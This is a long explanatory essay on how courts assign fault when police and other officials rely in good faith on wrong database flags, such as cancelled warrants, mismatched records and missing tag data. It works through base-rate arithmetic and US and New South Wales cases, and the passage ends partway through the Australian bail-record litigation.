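# Good-faith reliance on wrong automated flags: how institutions assign fault, and what AI oversight can learn

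## What a wrong automated flag is and who can be at fault

An automated flag is a machine record or output that marks a person, object or event as calling for action. Police officers, employers, lenders and benefits officials act on such flags every day, for example when a computer lists a warrant as active, a job applicant as lacking permission to work, or a claim as suspected fraud. People who act on a wrong flag may have behaved exactly as a careful colleague would, but the harm to the other person is the same whether or not they were careful. Courts and legislatures then have to decide whose mistake it was and who, if anyone, pays for it.

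In an invented case, a court cancels the warrant against Ruth Adler on Monday, after she has paid the overdue fine behind it. The county sheriff's office keeps the warrant database, and a clerk there leaves the cancellation notice in a tray. On Friday a city police officer stops Adler over a broken tail light, runs her licence through the terminal in his car, sees the warrant listed as active and arrests her. She spends the night in a cell.

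Adler is the flagged person. The officer is the relying person, the one who acts on the flag. The sheriff's office is the record keeper, the body that creates, maintains or supplies the data or system behind the flag. The city police department employs the officer, chose his terminal, and decided whether officers must telephone the sheriff to confirm a warrant before acting on it. The department's role is easy to overlook because nobody else there mishandled the notice or made the arrest.

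The officer acted on a flag he honestly believed was correct, which is called good-faith reliance. Most legal tests also require the belief to be reasonable, which is usually harder to show than honesty.

### Where the error enters

Adler's flag was stale, because the entry was true on Sunday but false by Monday evening. It looked the same on the officer's screen on both days, so the officer could not have spotted the error without contacting someone who had the court's file. The record keeper could have prevented the error by comparing its entries with the court's list each night, or by making entries expire unless someone renewed them.

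A flag can also rest on a current record that belongs to somebody else. If the warrant is for another Ruth Adler, born eleven years earlier, the data are accurate but the match is wrong. The person relying on the flag has a better chance of catching this error, because a date of birth, a photograph or a middle name may be on the same screen.

In other cases, the false information comes from a software inference rather than a clerk's entry. For example, a program flags a claimant for suspected fraud because two income figures differ, even though both are accurate and cover different months. Correcting the records would not help because the fault lies in the rule or the model, and the same error will recur for everyone with similar data.

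Finally, the flag can be correct and its recipient can misread it. A hurried official might treat "possible match, check identity" as a confirmed identification. The official seems to be at fault, but a designer who put the caution in small grey type under a large red banner also contributed to the mistake, as did an employer who never explained what the banner means.

### Why most flags can be wrong when the system is accurate

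A false positive is a flag on someone or something that did not call for one. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. When targets are rare, this value can be very low even if the system flags only a small share of the cases that don't call for a flag, though people often assume otherwise.

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are true targets. It catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In round numbers:

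| | True targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 flags are right, or about 9%, but the system classifies 99.9% of all people correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. The first percentage is a share of flags, and the second is a share of everyone screened. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets who are wrongly flagged, but an officer looking at a flag needs to know what share of flags are wrong.

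In general, if *p* is the share of true targets in the population, *s* the share of targets that the system catches and *f* the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching all 100 targets instead of 99 barely changes the share of flags that are correct, raising it from 9.0% to 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate raises it to about 17%. For nine flags in ten to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about 11 of the 999,900 non-targets, or roughly one in 91,000. The population matters just as much. If the same software were used on 10,000 people of whom 100 are targets, about 91% of its flags would be correct, so a figure measured in one setting can be badly misleading in another.

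Trained professionals get this wrong too. In a medical version of the exercise, physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test result had cancer. Cancer affected 1% of patients, and the test detected 80% of cancers but gave a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients. About 95 in 100 physicians answered around 75%. The correct answer is about 7.5%.

A second check helps if it is independent of the first and so provides corroboration, which is evidence for the flagged conclusion that does not derive from the flag. If a reviewer of the 1,099 flags confirms 99% of the true ones and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones, about 98 true flags and 50 false ones remain, so about two in three are now correct. A reviewer who only looks the name up again in the same database will confirm all 1,099, and the share that are correct stays at 9%.

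Stored records such as warrants pose a slightly different problem, since nobody is screening a population for a hidden trait. The reliability of a hit depends on what share of the entries that produce hits are still valid. Invalid entries tend to accumulate because police clear a live warrant when they serve it, while a cancelled warrant left in the file by mistake is not cleared this way and can lead to more than one arrest. The only way to learn the share of valid entries is an error-rate audit, which checks a sample of flags or records against the truth. The sheriff's office, for example, might compare each of 500 active entries with the court's file. An individual officer sees only a handful of hits a month, too few to work out the share from experience.

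### Degrees of fault, and paying without fault

The clerk's error could be anything from a reasonable mistake to an intentional wrong. Filing a cancellation as received, when the court sent it with the wrong case number, is a reasonable mistake, one that a careful person could make. Leaving the notice in a tray is negligence, a failure to take ordinary care. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, such as running the database with no procedure for cancellations. Recklessness adds awareness, as when supervisors know that many cancelled warrants still show as active and carry on regardless. Intent would be entering a warrant that the clerk knows does not exist.

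American courts use a scale much like this when police records are wrong. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer reasonably believed there was a warrant because another police employee had kept the records negligently. Both sides agreed that the arrest was still unconstitutional, but disagreed about whether prosecutors could use what the officer found. In the passage that Indiana Courts (2009) reprinted, the justices reserved the exclusion of evidence for police errors that were intentional, reckless or grossly negligent, and sometimes for ordinary carelessness if it amounted to "recurring or systemic negligence". The extract from Oxford University Press adds that exclusion would be justified if police were reckless in maintaining a warrant system or knowingly made false entries to prepare later false arrests.

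That threshold applies to only one legal question. An ordinary suit for damages usually requires no more than negligence, so the clerk with the tray could lose a civil case over carelessness that would not lead a court to exclude the prosecutor's evidence. The phrase about systemic negligence matters especially for record keepers, because it allows a court to find fault in a pattern of small lapses, even if none would count for much alone.

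An institution is more at fault for acting on a wrong flag if it knew its flags were often wrong, which gives institutions an incentive not to measure their error rates. A department that has found 91% of its flags to be wrong can hardly claim it made a reasonable mistake when it acts on the next one without checking. That claim is more likely to succeed if the department never measured, unless a court treats the failure to measure as negligence.

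The law can also make someone pay without proof that they were at fault. Under strict liability, a legislature could require the sheriff's office to compensate anyone arrested on a cancelled warrant, however careful the office had been. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Strict liability would help Adler because she would not have to find out what happened inside the office. It also puts the cost on a body that can reduce errors. The standard worry is that a record keeper that pays for every false flag and nothing for a missed one may become overcautious and stop issuing flags that are probably right.

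### How the law protects the relying person

Suppose the officer found drugs in Adler's pocket. Under the good-faith exception, a US court may let the prosecutor use them in her criminal trial despite the unlawful arrest, if the police reasonably relied on the mistake. That decision does not settle whether anyone owes her money for the night in the cell.

Qualified immunity shields American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which prepares legal briefings for Congress, says the doctrine aims to give officials "breathing room" for reasonable mistakes of fact and law, and covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". The older justification is that police have a duty to act on valid warrants but, without some protection, would risk paying damages for acting on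 invalid ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Policing the Police* sets out a two-part test: whether the facts the plaintiff alleges amount to a constitutional violation, and whether the right was clearly established at the time. An official who succeeds on either part avoids both damages and the burden of defending the suit.

The second part is hard to meet. In the Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a Vermont police sergeant had used a painful wristlock to lift a protester who refused to leave the state capitol. An appeals court had sent the case to a jury, citing an earlier decision about force against passive protesters. The justices reversed because they found no case holding that a routine wristlock after a warning was unconstitutional by itself, and they required precedent to define the right with a "high degree of specificity". Three justices dissented, arguing that earlier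 law need not match the facts so closely. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's complaint that the majority had made the doctrine an "absolute shield" for police. The case did not involve databases, but the test is the same, and it is hard on the first people harmed by a new kind of flag because a new technology has produced few or no precedents.

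Employers and lenders cannot count on qualified immunity, which exists for officials. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused it to private citizens who had used an unconstitutional public procedure in the belief that it was valid. Private parties may instead have a statutory safe harbour, a rule that protects from liability anyone who acts as the statute describes. Federal law gives one to employers who rely in good faith on E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether workers may work in the United States. An advantage of a safe harbour is that people can know about it before they act. How good it is depends on what the legislature requires in exchange. If following the flag is enough, the person relying on it has little legal reason to investigate further.

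### Excusing one party does not decide who else pays

If the officer in her case is immune, Adler may still have a claim against the sheriff's office or the city, or she may have no claim at all. Each possibility depends on a separate rule. A real case in Atlanta shows how much the outcomes can differ.

Before dawn on 18 October 2017, the FBI agent Lawrence Guerra led a SWAT team to arrest a gang member. The right address was 3741 Landau Lane, but according to the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, Guerra's personal GPS device directed him to 3756 Denville Trace. The agents broke down the door, set off a flash-bang grenade, handcuffed Toi Cliatt and held Trina Martin at gunpoint while her seven-year-old son was in another room. They discovered the mistake when one of them saw the address on a piece of mail, though they could have checked the house number from the street before going in.

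The family sued both the agent and the United States. A trial judge gave Guerra immunity in 2022, and the claims against the government also failed. Those claims were brought under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek compensation from the government for injuries its employees cause at work. As the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains, the Act excludes certain intentional wrongs such as assault, but a proviso restores those claims when a law enforcement officer is responsible. The Act also excludes claims based on an official's "discretionary function", meaning decisions that involve judgment or choice. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit. It rejected one of the government's defences but held that the proviso does not override the exclusion for discretionary decisions, and it told the appeals court to decide whether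 that exclusion covered this raid.

On 7 October 2026, three appeals court judges shielded the government but removed the agent's immunity, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). They wrote that a reasonable jury could conclude that he had "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error". The ruling allows the case against him to go to trial but does not find him at fault. *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges* (Manins, 2026) adds that three houses and a cross street separated the two homes, and that Guerra threw the GPS device away without explaining why. Without the device, it is very hard to check whether it gave a wrong direction or he misread a right one.

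Nine years after the raid, the family can take a claim against one agent to a jury, but for now it cannot take the government that employed him to trial. This is a strange result if liability is meant to prevent the next raid, because the government sets the procedures for confirming an address. The judges called their court's precedent on such claims "a mess" and, as Manins reports, saw an apparent conflict with what Congress intended. In 2025, Sotomayor noted that Congress added the law enforcement proviso after earlier wrong-house raids, and she doubted that the exclusion for discretionary decisions was meant to protect choices like these. In late November 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*, the full appeals court was considering whether to rehear the question of the government's liability.

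## Arrests on cancelled warrants in the United States

Cases like Ruth Adler's mostly reach American judges through criminal trials. When police arrest someone on a cancelled warrant and find nothing, they let the person go, and usually no court hears about it. When they find drugs or a gun, prosecutors bring charges and the defence asks the judge to keep the evidence from the jury. The law on cancelled warrants therefore comes largely from cases where the defendant was carrying something illegal. Judges have to weigh protecting everyone else in the database from wrongful arrest against the possibility of letting that defendant go.

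### How courts came to excuse reasonable mistakes

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To arrest someone, police usually need a warrant or probable cause (good grounds to believe the person has committed a crime). The amendment sets no penalty for violations, so judges created the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using evidence at trial if police got it through an unlawful search or arrest. The Supreme Court applied the rule in a federal case in 1914, after officers had twice entered a man's home without a warrant and taken his papers. It extended the rule to the states in 1961.

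The rule has many critics because the evidence it keeps out is usually reliable. Drugs that police find during an unlawful arrest are still good evidence that the person had them.

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court made a large exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States* (2009), police had followed up a tip about drug dealing, watched several homes and obtained a search warrant from a magistrate. A trial judge later decided that their evidence had been too weak to justify the warrant. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the evidence from the search, because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant and the magistrate had made the mistake. The justices wrote that penalising the police for the magistrate's error "cannot logically contribute to the deterrence of Fourth Amendment violations".

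This is the good-faith exception, a name that Chief Justice John Roberts has since called perhaps confusing. Judges applying it ask whether a reasonably well trained officer would have known, in the same circumstances, that the search was illegal, not whether the officer was sincere.

*Leon* involved an existing warrant that a magistrate had approved, whereas in the database cases only a record of a warrant remained by the time of the arrest.

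### A clerk's missing telephone call

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) began with a traffic stop. In January 1991 a Phoenix police officer, Bryan Sargent, saw Isaac Evans driving the wrong way down a one-way street in front of the police station. The terminal in Sargent's car showed a suspended licence and a warrant for Evans's arrest on a minor charge. As the police handcuffed him, Evans dropped a hand-rolled cigarette that smelled of marijuana, and they found a bag of marijuana under the passenger seat.

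A judge had quashed the warrant 17 days earlier, when Evans came to court over the traffic violations behind it. Under the court's procedure, a clerk should then have telephoned the sheriff's office to have the entry deleted, and recorded in Evans's file who had spoken to whom. The file contained no such note, and the sheriff's office had no record of a call. A court clerk seems to have been at fault, but the trial judge never decided whether the court or the sheriff's office was responsible. He threw out the evidence because the state was at fault either way.

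The Arizona Supreme Court agreed with Evans, hoping that excluding the evidence would make the people who keep criminal records more careful. The US Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the exclusionary rule exists to deter the police, and that nothing suggested court staff were inclined to ignore the Fourth Amendment. Most important, in his view, clerks have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds, so losing the evidence would not change how they work. It would not change the officer's behaviour either, since the trial judge had said that Sargent would have been derelict in his duty if he had let Evans go.

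Three of the seven justices in the majority had reservations. Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by David Souter and Stephen Breyer, pointed out that an officer can be innocent of a clerk's mistake and still be unreasonable to trust the system that contains it. Her example was a system that has no mechanism to keep it accurate over time and "routinely leads to false arrests". Police may not act on an informant's tip without some reason to think the informant reliable, and O'Connor thought a database deserved at least as much scrutiny. She acknowledged that, by the same comparison, an arrest based on a source that has proved reliable does not become unlawful just because one piece of information later turns out to be false.

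Souter, joined by Breyer, wrote that the case left open whether the rule excluding evidence should cover the government as a whole, if the rule puts pressure only on the police and other parts of government also cause false arrests. He suggested that without this broader coverage, there might be no reasonable expectation of keeping false arrests to an acceptable minimum.

### A warrant recalled five months earlier

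*Evans* did not settle whether courts should exclude evidence when the police themselves keep the faulty record. Some courts excluded it, as the Arkansas Supreme Court did in 2002. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in favour of prosecutors, by five votes to four, in *Herring v. United States* (2009).

On 7 July 2004, Bennie Dean Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. Mark Anderson, an investigator there, asked the county's warrant clerk whether there was a warrant for Herring's arrest. She found none, so Anderson had her call the clerk in neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active warrant for failing to appear on a felony charge. Anderson and a deputy followed Herring out of the lot, pulled him over and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his vehicle, a pistol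 that he could not lawfully possess because he had a felony conviction.

Meanwhile, Coffee County had asked the Dale County clerk to fax a copy of the warrant. When she could not find it, she called the court and learned that it had been recalled five months before. Her warning reached Anderson within 10 to 15 minutes of the first inquiry, but he had already arrested Herring. Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, gave Coffee County credit for requesting the fax, since the request exposed the error so quickly. But such a request can prevent a mistaken arrest only if the officer waits for the answer. If Anderson had waited, he would have had no reason to stop Herring.

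Roberts's argument for admitting the evidence runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges created the exclusionary rule to prevent future violations. It is not a personal right of the defendant.
2. A court should therefore exclude evidence only if this will noticeably deter police misconduct, and only if the benefit outweighs the cost.
3. The cost is substantial, because guilty and possibly dangerous people may go free.
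4. The benefit depends on how culpable the police were. The threat of losing evidence can influence a deliberate choice to break the rules, but it does much less to prevent a careless lapse.
5. The Dale County error was an isolated piece of negligence, some way removed from the arrest itself.

Herring's jury could therefore see the gun and the drugs. The same reasoning led to the threshold quoted earlier, under which courts can exclude evidence only if the error involved gross negligence or worse, or lesser carelessness that was recurring or systemic.

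### Whether losing evidence would improve the records

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the exclusionary rule does more than deter future errors. In her view, it also keeps courts from becoming partners in unlawful conduct and assures the public that the government will not profit from it. If she is right, it matters less how many future errors each exclusion prevents. But she also argued that the majority was wrong on its own terms, and that argument is more useful to anyone designing a record system.

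Her main reply was that liability can deter carelessness. Negligence law assumes that people take more care when they have to pay for carelessness, and a company that must pay for its employees' mistakes has a reason to supervise them. Similarly, she argued, the risk of losing evidence gives managers a reason to "monitor the performance of the systems they install". The sheriff who decides how the office handles recalled warrants can take the Fourth Amendment into account, even though the clerk who forgets an entry may never think about it.

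Dale County had obvious ways to improve its warrant records. The court clerk's office was in the basement of the sheriff's building, but the two offices' records were not linked electronically. When a court recalled a warrant, someone had to find the paper copy in one of two or three places, return it to the clerk and separately update the computer. In Herring's case, an unidentified employee returned the paper copy but did not update the computer. There was no evidence that anyone routinely checked the database for accuracy.

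Roberts did not dispute that liability for negligence encourages care. In a footnote he wrote that excluding the evidence might well have some deterrent effect, but that it was "not worth the cost". The disagreement therefore depends on how many bad arrests exclusion would prevent and how many convictions it would lose, and neither side had an estimate of either number.

Justice John Paul Stevens had already pointed out in his *Evans* dissent that if errors in warrant records are rare, courts will rarely have to exclude evidence because of them, so a strict rule would lose few convictions. Common errors would mean more lost convictions, but also more false arrests for the rule to prevent. Rarity by itself is therefore a weak argument against exclusion, though judges in both cases treated it as an important one.

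A better argument for the majority came from the appeals court in Herring's case. According to *Leading Cases*, a 2009 commentary in the Harvard Law Review, that court doubted that throwing out a Coffee County case would make anyone in Dale County more careful. Ginsburg answered that courts have to consider the conduct of all the officers involved, wherever they work. That is a fair reading of precedent, but it does not explain why Dale County would become more careful. The loss falls first on the prosecutor and then on the arresting officers. They can complain to the record keeper or stop trusting its entries, but the record keeper loses nothing. The rule should work best when one department both keeps the records and makes the arrests.

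The government also argued that police already have good reason to keep accurate records, because pointless arrests waste time and put officers in danger. Ginsburg thought the facts of the case suggested otherwise. Herring had told the district attorney that he suspected Anderson of involvement in the killing of a local teenager, and Anderson had pressed him to drop the accusation. In her account, Anderson wanted to arrest Herring and went looking for a record that would justify it. An officer with that motive wouldn't mind if the database still listed cancelled warrants as active.

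Her last point was that the alternatives to exclusion are poor. Qualified immunity would protect the arresting officer from a damages suit, and under federal civil rights law a police department is not liable for its employees' negligence. A plaintiff can still sue over a department's own policy or custom, but would have to prove that it had one. In Australia, young people have sued the police for damages over outdated bail records. Unlike exclusion, damages can offer a remedy to someone who was carrying nothing illegal.

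Breyer, in a separate dissent, wanted a simpler rule under which courts would exclude the evidence if police staff caused the error and admit it if court staff did. Judges would not have to decide how much blame the error deserved. But the outcome would depend on who forgot to update the entry, even though the person arrested cannot know who that was and is affected the same way in either case. In *Evans*, Ginsburg had called the distinction between court and police errors artificial because both contribute to the same database.

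Lower courts soon had to decide whether *Herring* ended exclusion only for minor record-keeping errors or for all merely negligent police mistakes. Later in 2009 the Harvard commentary found courts leaning towards the broader reading. If that is right, a case about a county's record-keeping has also loosened the exclusionary rule for other kinds of police carelessness.

### The defendant has to prove a pattern

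Even under *Herring*, a defendant can win by showing that the errors are systemic. Roberts wrote that in such a case it "might be reckless for officers to rely on an unreliable warrant system". To show systemic errors, the defendant needs to know how often the system is wrong. Only the record keeper would have that information, and it may never have collected it.

Herring had almost no evidence that such errors were common. Anderson testified that he had never had reason to question a Dale County warrant, and the two clerks said they could remember no similar mix-up. At an earlier hearing, the Dale County clerk had answered "several times" when the lawyers asked how often there had been problems communicating about warrants, but she later said she misspoke, and the trial judge found no credible evidence of routine problems. The Supreme Court's finding that the error was isolated therefore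 rested on what three people could remember. None of them would have known about a cancelled warrant that was still in the computer but had not yet led to an arrest, as Herring's was for five months.

The evidence in *Evans* shows that an estimate from memory can miss errors that a search of the files finds. The court's chief clerk, who had been in the job for eight years, estimated that such errors happened about once every three or four years, which would mean two or three in her time there. But she said that after discovering the error in Evans's case, staff searched all the files and found "three other ones on that same day", bringing the total to four. Fortunately, she said, not all of those people had been arrested. It isn't clear from her answer whether a problem on that one day caused all four errors, which would make the discrepancy less alarming.

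Rehnquist cited her estimate and mentioned the search as evidence that the clerks had acted responsibly, but he did not mention what they found. Stevens quoted the whole exchange in a footnote. Fourteen years later, Roberts used the same "every three or four years" as a benchmark and concluded that errors were even rarer in Dale County. In effect, the clerk's guess became the standard for a reliable database, even though it did not fit the result of the only actual check in either case, which she had also described.

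O'Connor's example of an unreasonable system had no mechanism for ensuring accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. Ginsburg's description of Dale County comes close to meeting the first condition. Roberts, quoting O'Connor, emphasized "routinely", and nobody could prove that false arrests there were routine. But an office that never checks its records will seldom learn that its errors are routine, so requiring both conditions protects the offices that check least.

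Ginsburg asked how a defendant without money was supposed to make the required showing. If defendants could demand documents, and if necessary an audit of the police database, she thought the majority had created a considerable burden for courts and police. The majority did not say who would carry out or pay for such an audit. An obvious alternative would be to require the record keeper to show that it has recently sampled its entries, and to presume the system unreliable if it has not. That would reverse the existing incentive, because a department could then benefit from accurate records only if it had measured their accuracy.

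### A database with no entries to find

In one later case, a defendant did get evidence about how a database worked. In 2010 a Kansas state trooper, Andrew Dean, noticed a minivan with a 30-day temporary Colorado registration tag. The tag looked genuine and had not expired, but Dean asked a dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher reported that nothing had come back and, when Dean asked what that meant, said that Colorado temporary tags "usually don't return". Dean stopped the van solely because the record was missing. The driver, Antonio Esquivel-Rios, agreed to a search, and Dean found more than a pound of methamphetamine in a secret compartment.

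A brief traffic stop needs only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. Courts had often accepted a missing registration as enough. On the first appeal, Gorsuch (2013), in *United States v. Esquivel-Rios*, sent the case back because the trial judge had ignored the dispatcher's warning. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, explained the problem with two imaginary sets of 1,000 temporary tags:

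| | Forgery is common | Forgery is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Forged tags, which return nothing | 200 | 5 |
| Genuine tags that also return nothing | 301 | 496 |
| All tags that return nothing | 501 | 501 |
| Share of these that are forged | about 40% | about 1% |

The trooper would get the same message equally often in both cases. Gorsuch thought a missing record would very likely justify a stop if it meant a 40% chance of forgery, but would give an officer hardly any reason to suspect a particular driver if the chance was 1%. These percentages are the positive predictive value from the previous section, which judges rarely work out in an opinion. He added that judges need not become statisticians in every case, but he found it hard to avoid the numbers when a stop depends entirely on a database with an apparent flaw.

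The trial judge then heard from the people who ran the Colorado systems, and their testimony showed that the check was even less informative than in either example. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation kept the database that police could search. The state's Department of Revenue held the temporary tag records and did not share them with the bureau, so in 2010 the police database contained none. Every query about a temporary tag came back "not on file", whether the tag was genuine or forged, so Dean learned nothing about the minivan from the check. In the formula given earlier, *s* and *f* both equal 1, and the positive predictive value equals *p*, the share of temporary tags that are forged.

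The system gave no warning that it lacked this type of record. Neither Dean nor the dispatcher had any training on the gap, and people in law enforcement generally learned of it from experience. Anyone who needed the information had to phone or message the Department of Revenue.

The trial judge decided that the stop had violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence. The appeals court upheld that result in *United States v. Esquivel-Rios* (Kelly, 2015). Judge Paul Kelly assumed a violation and considered only fault. He called the dispatcher's remark "equivocal and anecdotal", since "usually" is weaker than "never" and the dispatcher did not know the reason. Dean wrongly believed that he had obtained information on such tags before. The court therefore did not consider his reliance grossly negligent.

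The court also did not find systemic negligence in Colorado. Kelly wrote that the bureau had not failed to update entries or made routine errors, but lacked the information. In Kelly's view, how agencies share data and spend their resources is a matter of policy, and a police force is not negligent just because its database is incomplete. That is reasonable, since no database contains everything, but it does not fully address the narrower complaint that the bureau's system returned "not on file" for a whole class of vehicles without telling officers, who were using that result to stop drivers, that it had no data on them. A notice on the screen would have fixed this without any new data.

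Herring's lawyers warned that the Supreme Court's approach would encourage police departments to keep their officers ignorant. Roberts called the fear unfounded, because a department could not deliberately use uninformed officers to get around the rules. Nobody in the Kansas case did so deliberately, but the test still favours officers who have not been told what the database leaves out. Dean's lack of training counted in the prosecution's favour, and Kelly remarked that the case might have been different for a Colorado officer, because police there seem to have known about the gap.

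In 2012, while the case was still in the courts, Colorado began loading temporary tags into the database, but only those issued from December 2011 onwards. The government then argued that excluding the evidence would deter nothing because the problem no longer existed. It is unclear whether the prosecution had anything to do with the repair.

### New Jersey's different path

State courts can give people more protection under their own constitutions than the U.S. Constitution requires. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the good-faith exception in 1987, in *State v. Novembrino*. It reasoned that excluding evidence vindicates the constitutional right and also deters police misconduct.

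That court's best-known ruling on a faulty warrant check is *State v. Handy* (Long, 2011). A police officer stopped Germaine Handy for riding a bicycle on the sidewalk and asked a dispatcher about warrants. The dispatcher said there was one, so the officer arrested Handy, searched him and found drugs. The warrant was ten years old and named a California resident whose first name was spelled differently and whose date of birth did not match Handy's. The dispatcher had these details but did not pass them on at once. The officer later tried to verify the warrant by telephone, but he reached voicemail and never received a call back. At the hearing, the state offered no evidence that Handy was the person named in the warrant.

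In *State v. Germaine A. Handy*, the trial judge thought the dispatcher had been unreasonable but admitted the evidence anyway. The New Jersey Supreme Court excluded it. According to the official summary of its decision, it was objectively unreasonable for the dispatcher to tell the officer that there was a warrant despite the differences in name and birth date, and doing so violated both the federal and state constitutions. The officer's innocence did not make the search lawful, because the dispatcher was also part of the police operation.

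The dissent in *State v. Handy* objected that excluding the evidence blamed the officer for somebody else's decision and was unlikely to have its intended effect. The objection is weaker in *Handy* than it would have been in *Herring*, because the dispatcher in *Handy* was directly giving an officer the grounds for an arrest and could have prevented the error by reading two lines of a record aloud. A police department can train dispatchers to do that, and has a reason to if its cases depend on it.

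*Handy* concerned a bad match, so it did not decide cases where the name is right but a court has cancelled the warrant. In *State v. Moore*, a New Jersey appeals panel had already excluded evidence on similar facts, even though the officer was blameless. When the question reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Shannon* (2015), three justices, including the chief justice, took the same view. They wrote in a concurring opinion that an officer's good-faith belief in a warrant cannot make an arrest lawful if there is neither a valid warrant nor probable cause.

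New Jersey has kept to this position on other paperwork errors. In a more recent case, the New Jersey Courts' *State of New Jersey vs. Carlene Harris and Norman A. Thomas*, police had put the wrong dates in an application for search warrants, which made their information look stale. Prosecutors said these were obvious typing errors. The court excluded the evidence anyway and repeated that an officer's good faith is not enough by itself. Critics of strict exclusion can fairly cite this result, since the police may well have had good grounds for the search.

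### What anyone knows about the error rate

The largest American index of warrants is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI computer system that shares records of wanted people, stolen cars and much else. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Evans*, Justice Ginsburg reported that it held more than 23 million records and served about 71,000 federal, state and local agencies. She was worried about its scale. A wrong entry in the NCIC reaches police across the country at once, rather than misleading a single office as a wrong card in a county filing cabinet would.

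Her example was Terry Dean Rogan. A man suspected of robbery and murder had been using Rogan's name, and in 1982 the Los Angeles police entered a warrant for Rogan into the NCIC without a physical description of the suspect. Over the next two years, police in Michigan and Oklahoma arrested Rogan four times, three times at gunpoint, after stopping him for minor traffic violations. Correcting the record after the first arrest would have prevented the other three. The warrant was still active but named the wrong man, and a fuller entry would have helped an officer spot the error.

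Such cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often. In *Herring*, Ginsburg also cited government reports on faults in criminal history records, terrorist watchlists and the data behind employment checks. Roberts replied that those databases had nothing to do with Dale County's. He was right that one system's error rate cannot be used for another, but that left both sides without a measured rate for the kind of record that led to Herring's arrest.

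The FBI makes each agency responsible for the accuracy of its own NCIC entries. Under FBI rules, the agency must periodically check its entries against the underlying documents, a process called validation, and an officer who gets a hit must confirm it with that agency before making an arrest. The FBI also audits each state's use of the system about every three years. These precautions are sensible, and the confirmation step would catch many stale warrants, but they are not a published audit of error rates, and they don't cover the many local warrants that never enter the national system.

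The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires federal agencies to keep records about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to treat them fairly. In March 2003 the Justice Department exempted the NCIC from that requirement, arguing that in law enforcement nobody can know in advance which information will turn out to be accurate or relevant. That argument makes sense for an unconfirmed tip, which may look worthless for months before it helps solve a case, but much less sense for a warrant, because the issuing court can confirm on any day whether it is still in force. The department could have limited the exemption to investigative material. Even without the exemption, the Act would not have covered Dale County's own database, because it applies only to federal agencies.

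In *Policing Criminal Justice Data* (2016), the law professors Wayne Logan and Andrew Guthrie Ferguson treat these gaps as a single problem. They contrast the "big data" that worries most privacy scholars with what they call small data, the entries about individual people. They argue that governments face little accountability for errors in these entries and that the people harmed have few legal remedies. Because larger systems are built from the same entries, Logan and Ferguson expect better entries to benefit criminal justice as a whole. This is a good reason to reconcile court and police files before adding software that draws further conclusions from them.

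No study appears to have measured the quality of warrant records before and after *Herring*, so it is unclear whether the decision made record keepers more careless, as Ginsburg's argument predicts, or made no difference, as the majority's does. In *Evans* she had called deterrence "an empirical question, not a logical one" and wanted states to be free to try different rules. State rules do differ. New Jersey rejected the good-faith exception long before 2009, so researchers could audit samples of warrants listed as active there and in states that follow *Herring*, and compare the share that had been cancelled. Archived copies of the databases, where they survive, would also allow a comparison with the years before 2009. Differences in funding and software would complicate the results, but even a rough count would be better evidence for judges than a clerk's recollection.

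## Young people arrested on outdated bail records in Australia

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the main litigation over outdated police records has been about damages for time in custody rather than evidence at a criminal trial.

In August 2010, police arrested 18-year-old Musa Konneh at his home in western Sydney for breaching bail. He was not on bail, because a court had dismissed his charges four days earlier. Police held him overnight, and the Children's Court released him. Two of his lawyers, Miranda Nagy and Mallory Tuckey, wrote in the Law Society Journal (2014) that he alleged officers had handcuffed and strip-searched him.

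In 2011 Konneh began a class action on behalf of young people whom police had arrested for breaching bail that had ended or a bail condition that no longer applied. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a legal centre, ran the case with the law firm Maurice Blackburn.

### How changes to bail failed to reach the police

The officers relied on the Computerised Operational Policing System (COPS), the main police database in New South Wales since 1994. Before a bail decision reached COPS, magistrates and prosecutors wrote it on their paper files, and staff at a court registry or a police station then had to read the handwriting and type the decision into a computer. In *Actions Against Police* (2012), a paper for a legal aid conference, the solicitor Peter O'Brien and the barrister Adrian Canceri, whose clients often had such claims, said they thought errors were inevitable as long as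 people had to retype scribbled notes.

If nobody recorded that a case had ended or that a court had altered the bail conditions partway through, the old conditions stayed on the officer's screen, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Conditional Settlement Reached*. Some entries had never been true, the Justice and Equity Centre (formerly PIAC) reports in *Compensation for young people falsely imprisoned*. Here too, a nightly comparison with the court's records would have caught both kinds of error.

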